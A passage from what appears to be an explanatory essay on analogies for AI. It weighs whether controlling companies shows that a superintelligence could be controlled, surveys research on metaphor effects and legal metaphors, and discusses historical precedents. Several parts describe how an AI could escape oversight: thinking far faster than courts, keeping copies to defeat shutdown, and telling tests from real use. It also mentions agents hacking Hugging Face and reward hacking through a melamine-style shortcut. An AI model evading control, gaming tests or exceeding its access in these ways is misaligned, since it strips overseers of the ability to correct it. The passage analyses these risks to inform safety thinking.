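Combining analogies to fill the gaps in each one can mislead, because a property borrowed from one source may depend on that source's other features. For example, we might borrow unity from the swarm and breadth of skill from the company. But ants in a nest have common interests because they are sisters, and they do fairly simple work. We can't infer that a million AI engineers would stay equally united while negotiating contracts and designing their own successors.

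### If we can control companies, could we control a superintelligence?

One common argument about control goes like this:

- Companies are superintelligent.
- We control companies.
- So we could control a superintelligence.

The argument uses "superintelligent" in two senses. The first line is true only if the word means "able to do some things that no individual can", but the conclusion is about a system that far exceeds people at nearly everything. How people control companies is still worth studying, because some of the same methods might work on a machine.

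Companies act slowly enough for courts and regulators to respond. If an AI thought a thousand times as fast as a person, a one-week trial would give it the equivalent of 19 years to think. Waiting for factories and deliveries would still slow it down, but those delays would give people little protection against an AI that can do harm entirely through computers.

People inside a company can also refuse orders or tell outsiders what it is doing. In 1996 Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, said on American television that the company manipulated nicotine. An AI would have no such people inside its mind. But for a while it would still need people to run its data centres and make its chips, and they could refuse to help if they realised what it was doing.

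The threat of personal punishment also restrains managers. Arbital points out that if a company had a rival's chief executive assassinated, the people taking the greatest legal risks would get only part of the benefit. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be a threat to shut it down or take away its computers, which would work only if the AI cared about the loss and had no copies elsewhere.

Governments and rivals of similar strength also restrain companies, and several AIs of similar ability might restrain each other in the same way. But Arbital warns that a small lead could become a large one. If two AI projects are two months apart and the leading AI starts thinking a thousand times as fast as a person, it gets more than 160 years' worth of thinking before the second one catches up. Even if the AIs were equally capable, they would protect people only if some of them had a reason to take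 people's side.

Finally, the comparison with companies can make control look easier than it is, because people can usually understand what a company is trying to do, whereas a superintelligence might use tactics that no human has imagined. It can also make control look harder than it is, because developers can do things to an AI that regulators can't do to a company. They can record every action it takes, run it through thousands of simulated situations, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong, though these methods have to work before the AI learns to tell a test from the real world.

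The second line of the argument is doubtful too, because control of companies has sometimes failed. The East India Company began in 1600 as an English trading firm, but by the late eighteenth century it had its own army and collected taxes in Bengal. A letter from London took about half a year to reach its officials there. Parliament began regulating the company in 1773, but it ruled large parts of India until 1858, when the British government took over after a major rebellion. The company was made up entirely of people, but it was far away, well armed and stronger than many of its neighbours.

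The argument therefore supports only the much narrower conclusion that we may be able to control an AI in some of the ways we control companies if it acts at a speed people can follow, needs their help, and faces others of equal strength. Our experience with companies becomes less useful as developers move further from those conditions.

### Do metaphors change what people think?

Bad comparisons matter more because people act on them. The best-known evidence of this comes from research on crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked people how to deal with crime in a city after reading a description that called the crime either a beast or a virus. Those who read about a beast were more likely to want stricter law enforcement, while those who read about a virus put more emphasis on social reform. This difference was larger than the existing difference in opinion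 between Democrats and Republicans. When asked what had influenced them, people pointed to other information in the text, often the statistics, rather than the metaphor.

The metaphor shifted opinions without reversing them, since law enforcement was still the more popular answer among people who had read about a virus. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same two researchers again found an influence when people chose from a list of policies instead of suggesting their own. Gerard Steen and two colleagues then ran four follow-up experiments, published in 2014, which added a version of the text without either metaphor. They found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read, and that the metaphor had no effect. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky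 reported that public opinion about crime had shifted, but that metaphors still made a difference. The effect may be real, but it is probably smaller or less dependable than the original result suggested.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested wording about AI directly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Their 815 American participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Most of them read about either language models or recommendation systems, and the text came in two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to the mechanisms behind them.

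The human-like wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The measures included who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of it. After a separate group of 97 people read articles that warned of severe dangers from AI, they viewed its effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop in confidence.

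Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content may matter more than its style. This is somewhat reassuring about words like "think", at least over a single session, but less so about the comparisons people use for superintelligence, because comparing AI with an ant colony or a conqueror adds content as well as style. One of the warning articles compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons, and we can't tell from the experiment how much that comparison contributed.

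*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors that more than 12,000 Americans chose for AI between May 2023 and August 2024, and found that they were related to people's trust in AI and willingness to use it. But this was a survey, so it can't show whether calling AI a thief makes people distrust it or reflects distrust they already have.

### When a metaphor becomes a rule

Metaphors may have more influence on law, because judges often decide a new case by asking which earlier one it resembles. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, including a brain, an alien, a tool, a slave, a weapon and the new electricity. Each draws attention to different problems. A government that thinks of AI as electricity might concentrate on spreading its benefits, while one that thinks of it as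 a nuclear weapon might concentrate on who has it.

A choice between metaphors can decide a legal question. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences under international law. In copyright cases, artists have described image generators as collage tools that contain compressed copies of their work, which would mean that the company that made the generator has copied their pictures. Critics of that description prefer to compare a model with an inspector who measures every detail of a picture without keeping it, in which case the company may not have broken the law.

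Maas also warns that governments may leave gaps in regulation if they treat AI as just another product, because product safety rules don't cover risks that arise during development. OpenAI's agents, for example, were still in development when they hacked Hugging Face.

Much of the evidence about how analogies affect policy comes from case studies, which can't easily separate causes from effects. For example, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and later created a Cyber Command. Maas says the metaphor supported this decision, but military leaders may also have liked the metaphor because they already wanted a larger role. His most useful warning, which applies either way, is that once people are used to a metaphor, they may forget that others were available, or credit the technology with features that only the metaphor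 has.

### In defence of analogy

One response to these problems is to stop using analogies. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) argues that modern AI is fundamentally new, and that articles claiming it is "nothing new because it is just like X" deserve deep suspicion. That suspicion is healthy, but avoiding comparisons altogether would be hard. Even the terms "neural network" and "machine learning" began as comparisons with brains and with people who learn.

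Analogies have also led to major discoveries. Keith Holyoak's *Analogy* gives the example of Charles Darwin, who compared natural selection with how farmers breed animals. The two look very different because nature, unlike a breeder, doesn't choose which animals reproduce. But in both cases some animals leave more offspring than others and pass on their traits, which changes the population. The analogy worked because this important cause was the same. Darwin then spent years collecting evidence for it.

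Analogies also have more modest uses. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a collection of comparisons, lists several, including helping intuition, saving time and checking for consistency. For instance, someone who claims that greater intelligence could never give a machine much power should be able to explain why it gave humans so much power over gorillas, and may have a good answer, such as culture.

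A single precedent can also refute a claim that something never happens. For example, the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro show that a small group can take over a much larger society, though both men had many local allies. A catalogue from January 2026 uses this approach to answer people who dismiss the dangers of superintelligence as fantasy. It lists thirteen ways a superintelligence might go wrong and gives several historical precedents for each. It illustrates the danger of relying on powerful servants with the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors but murdered some of them, and the Janissaries, slave soldiers who killed an Ottoman sultan.

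The catalogue shows that such things can happen, but not how often, because it mostly collects cases that ended badly. The pope's Swiss Guard has served since 1506, and most of its members died defending Clement VII when an army sacked Rome in 1527. To estimate how often armed servants turn on their employers, we would also need to count loyal ones like the Swiss Guard. Even an accurate count would only cover human soldiers, who rebelled over things like pay and privileges.

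Some precedents carry over to machines better than others. In China, buyers tested milk for nitrogen as a sign of protein, so some suppliers added melamine, a chemical rich in nitrogen. In 2008 the contaminated milk made about 300,000 infants ill. The suppliers acted out of greed, but a machine could do something similar without any human motive. It would need only a reward for passing a test and an easier way to pass than doing the job properly.
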